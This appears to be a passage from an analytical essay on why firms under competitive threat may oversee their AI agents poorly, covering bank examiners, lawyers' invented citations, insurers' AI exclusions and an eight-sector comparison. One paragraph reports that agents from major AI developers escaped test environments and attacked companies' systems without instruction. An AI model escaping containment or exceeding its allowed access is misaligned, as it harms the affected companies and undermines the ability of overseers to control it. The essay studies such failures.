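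Bank regulators issued advice on agents in the autumn. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. The framework suggests that controls should depend on what an agent could do wrong, not how advanced it is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

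A bank's agent is likely to get some attention from an examiner, which is more than an agent at a retailer or newspaper can expect. The OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence sets no enforceable requirements (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026), but banks usually follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). Regulators have also been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). However, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for them to criticize banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

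### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts usually act on AI mistakes after they happen. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of cases in which AI invented legal material. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports 2,203 cases in the database, 1,264 of them from 2026. American cases involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). Lawyers also use AI more each year, so the error rate per filing may not have risen, but sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing invented material.

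The penalties vary widely. For the two weeks to May 6, 2026, Charlotin listed 18 American cases involving a lawyer. Nine carried a financial penalty, and the median was $2,500. An Oregon case cost one lawyer $109,700, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied.

If checking a brief takes three hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, the check costs $900 in lost billing. If the only risk is a typical penalty of $2,500, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of paying the penalty is above 36 percent. But lawyers can also lose their licenses. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice.

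Opposing lawyers may be a better check than the judge, because they want to win and can look up every case cited. They have also learned to ask to be paid for the time this takes, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Nobody has a similar reason to look for mistakes in a contract or a letter of advice until the parties have a dispute, perhaps years later.

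### Insurers

Insurers could act as private regulators by covering only firms that check their agents, but many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead. Verisk, an insurance data company, has written standard clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims involving generative AI, including claims for injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the clauses define generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses, including code, which would cover most AI agents. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors.

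It is unclear how many policies contain these clauses. Lucas (2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading and that most customers had not checked their cover (*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Insurers that cover cyberattacks have mostly clarified their wording, but some are discussing an exclusion for costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed (Claims Journal, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion and noted that there had been very few claims (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when policies cover more.

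Excluding AI from insurance coverage should improve care at healthy firms but do little at failing ones, whose victims may also go unpaid. In the worked example, a fully insured firm whose insurer asks no questions bears none of the $10 million loss, so it skips the check. Once the insurer excludes AI, a firm with $20 million in assets bears the whole loss and starts checking. A firm with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from skipping the check is $60,000, well below the check's $200,000 cost. The legal scholar Steven Shavell named this the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986.

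### Eight sectors compared

In the table, E marks a judgment based on evidence about the sector and I marks an inference.

| Sector | Threat | Hope | Hidden neglect | Outside harm | No veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center outsourcing | Yes (E): Teleperformance's shares fell after Klarna's announcement | Yes (E): Teleperformance is investing in AI | Partly (I): callers notice, but complain to the client | Yes (I): callers and clients bear most errors | Partly (I): clients can object |
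| Software outsourcing | Yes (E): clients want lower prices | Yes (E): firms are buying AI for their staff | Yes (I): faults can surface after the warranty ends | Yes (E): contracts usually cap liability | Partly (E): regulators supervise a few suppliers, such as Diligenta |
| Local news and marketing content | Yes (E): newspapers are losing readers and advertising | Yes (E): McClatchy plans to rebuild around AI | Yes (E): an audit found many false claims in published AI articles | Yes (I): readers and people misquoted bear the errors | Yes (I): nobody licenses or inspects the work |
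| Retail and travel booking | Partly (E): shopping agents could bypass advertising and commissions | Yes (E): Expedia and Booking.com opened services in ChatGPT | Partly (I): shoppers notice quickly, travelers perhaps only at the airport | Partly (I): sellers refund many mistakes | Partly (I): card companies can reverse payments |
| Law | Partly (I): AI reduces billable hours, but licensing limits competition | Partly (I): AI could let firms take more cases | In court, no (E); in contracts, yes (I) | Yes (I): clients lose cases or money | In court, no (E); elsewhere, partly (I) |
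| Banking and insurance | No (I): lending and underwriting still need licensed firms | Not at stake (I) | Yes (I): few customers challenge a refusal | Yes (I): customers bear wrong decisions | No (E): examiners ask about agents |
| Health care | No (I): patients still need licensed staff | Not at stake (I) | Yes (I): an error can look like ordinary illness | Yes (I): patients bear the errors | For treatment, no (E); for scheduling, yes (I) |
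| Aviation | No (I): AI does not replace flights | Not at stake (I) | Yes (E): the 737 MAX flew for over a year before its first crash | Partly (E): the crashes killed passengers but also cost Boeing heavily | For aircraft, no (E); for customer service, yes (I) |

Local news meets all five conditions, so it is the sector most likely to run agents with weak oversight. So far, newspapers mostly use AI to draft and rewrite articles, and McClatchy's agents are still only planned. The judgment about marketing is weaker because it applies evidence from newspapers to agencies that also charge for writing.

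Software outsourcing worries us more than local newspapers do, even though some outsourcing clients can demand checks. A false sentence in a local paper can hurt the person it describes, but an agent with access to a company's live systems could stop its orders, delete its records or pay the wrong people. An outsourcing firm may also repeat the mistake by using the same agent for many clients. The riskiest work is probably maintenance for mid-sized companies that have no regulator checking on them and no engineers of their own to review changes.

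Call centers come next, particularly those whose AI agents can issue refunds or change accounts. Banks, hospitals and airlines are likely to oversee agents well in their central activities and less well elsewhere. A hospital may require a doctor to approve every prescription and still let an unsupervised agent cancel appointments. Air Canada needs certification for its aircraft but did not need it for its customer service chatbot.

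### Predictions that could fail

If the forecast is right, threatened firms will have more agent incidents than unthreatened firms of the same size in the same sector. A fair test would measure the threat before deployment, for example by how much a firm's old business shrank over the previous three years, and would count incidents per firm using agents. If threatened firms had no more incidents than unthreatened ones, threat should be dropped as a predictor.

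If 2 percent of secure firms and 5 percent of threatened firms have a serious incident each year, a study would need about 600 firms in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the threatened firms' rate were only 2.2 percent, which would match the modest effects in the safety studies, the study would need about 80,000 firms in each group. A small survey that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the rates are the same.

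Other predictions are easier to test:

- Among newspapers of similar size, those whose owners lost the most revenue will publish more false claims per AI-written article. Researchers could test this by adding owners' accounts to the newspaper audit.
- The same outsourcing firm will review its agents' work more carefully for banks than for unregulated retailers. Contracts and change records would show this.
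- Lawyers' AI-assisted contracts and letters of advice will contain more invented or wrong references per page than their court filings.
- After insurers exclude AI, financially strong firms will add checks and weak ones will not.

The prediction about lawyers doesn't depend on threat. If it held and the newspaper prediction failed, this would suggest that hidden neglect and the lack of an outside check matter but threat adds little.

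### Who else might be careless

Entrants may be more reckless than any incumbent. New York's newest garages were more lenient than older ones when rivals were nearby, and some websites that publish AI-written news have no visible staff. The five conditions suggest which incumbents are likely to be careless, not that incumbents are the most careless firms. Incumbents matter because they have more customers and more access to other companies' systems. An entrant that harms 4 percent of its 10,000 customers harms 400 people, while an incumbent that harms 1 percent of its million customers harms 10,000.

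The forecast fits less well for secure leaders that race one another. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped controlled test environments and attacked companies' systems without direct instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, and because they happened during testing, they show poor containment rather than a failure to test. None of these companies is defending a declining business, but critics argue that AI developers take such risks because they are racing.

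In the comparison above, racing would raise m, the value a firm puts on saving money or time now, much as a threat does. Zillow and Boeing were also trying to catch up with rivals while still profitable. If secure firms in a race are as careless as threatened ones, the first condition should be pressure to catch up, whatever its source. The forecast for banks would then be worse, because banks compete hard with one another even though AI does not yet threaten their main business.

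Large clients may require the checks that a threatened supplier would rather skip. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) include proposed guidance from September on how banks should manage the risks of outside suppliers, so we expect an outsourcing firm to apply more checks to its work for banks than for retailers. But clients may not think to ask for checks, and outsourcing clients have been asking for lower prices, which leave suppliers with less money for review.

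Weak oversight may also come from a firm's small size rather than the threat of disruption. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained apparent AI errors. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90 percent of the total. Small firms are overrepresented, but not enormously, since about three-quarters of American lawyers in private practice worked alone or in firms of 20 or fewer in 2005, according to the American Bar Foundation.

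The plaintiff's lawyer was responsible in 56 percent of the cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so a tool that saves hours raises their income and doesn't threaten their business. Their mistakes probably come from having too many cases and nobody to check the work. Firm size therefore probably explains much of the carelessness in law and some of it in news, and any test of whether the threat of disruption makes firms careless has to compare firms of the same size.

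The distinction also affects which remedy would work. A small firm that lacks time would benefit from faster checking, and Charlotin has built a tool that looks for invented references automatically. A threatened firm that finds it profitable to skip checks might not use the tool unless a client, court or regulator required it.
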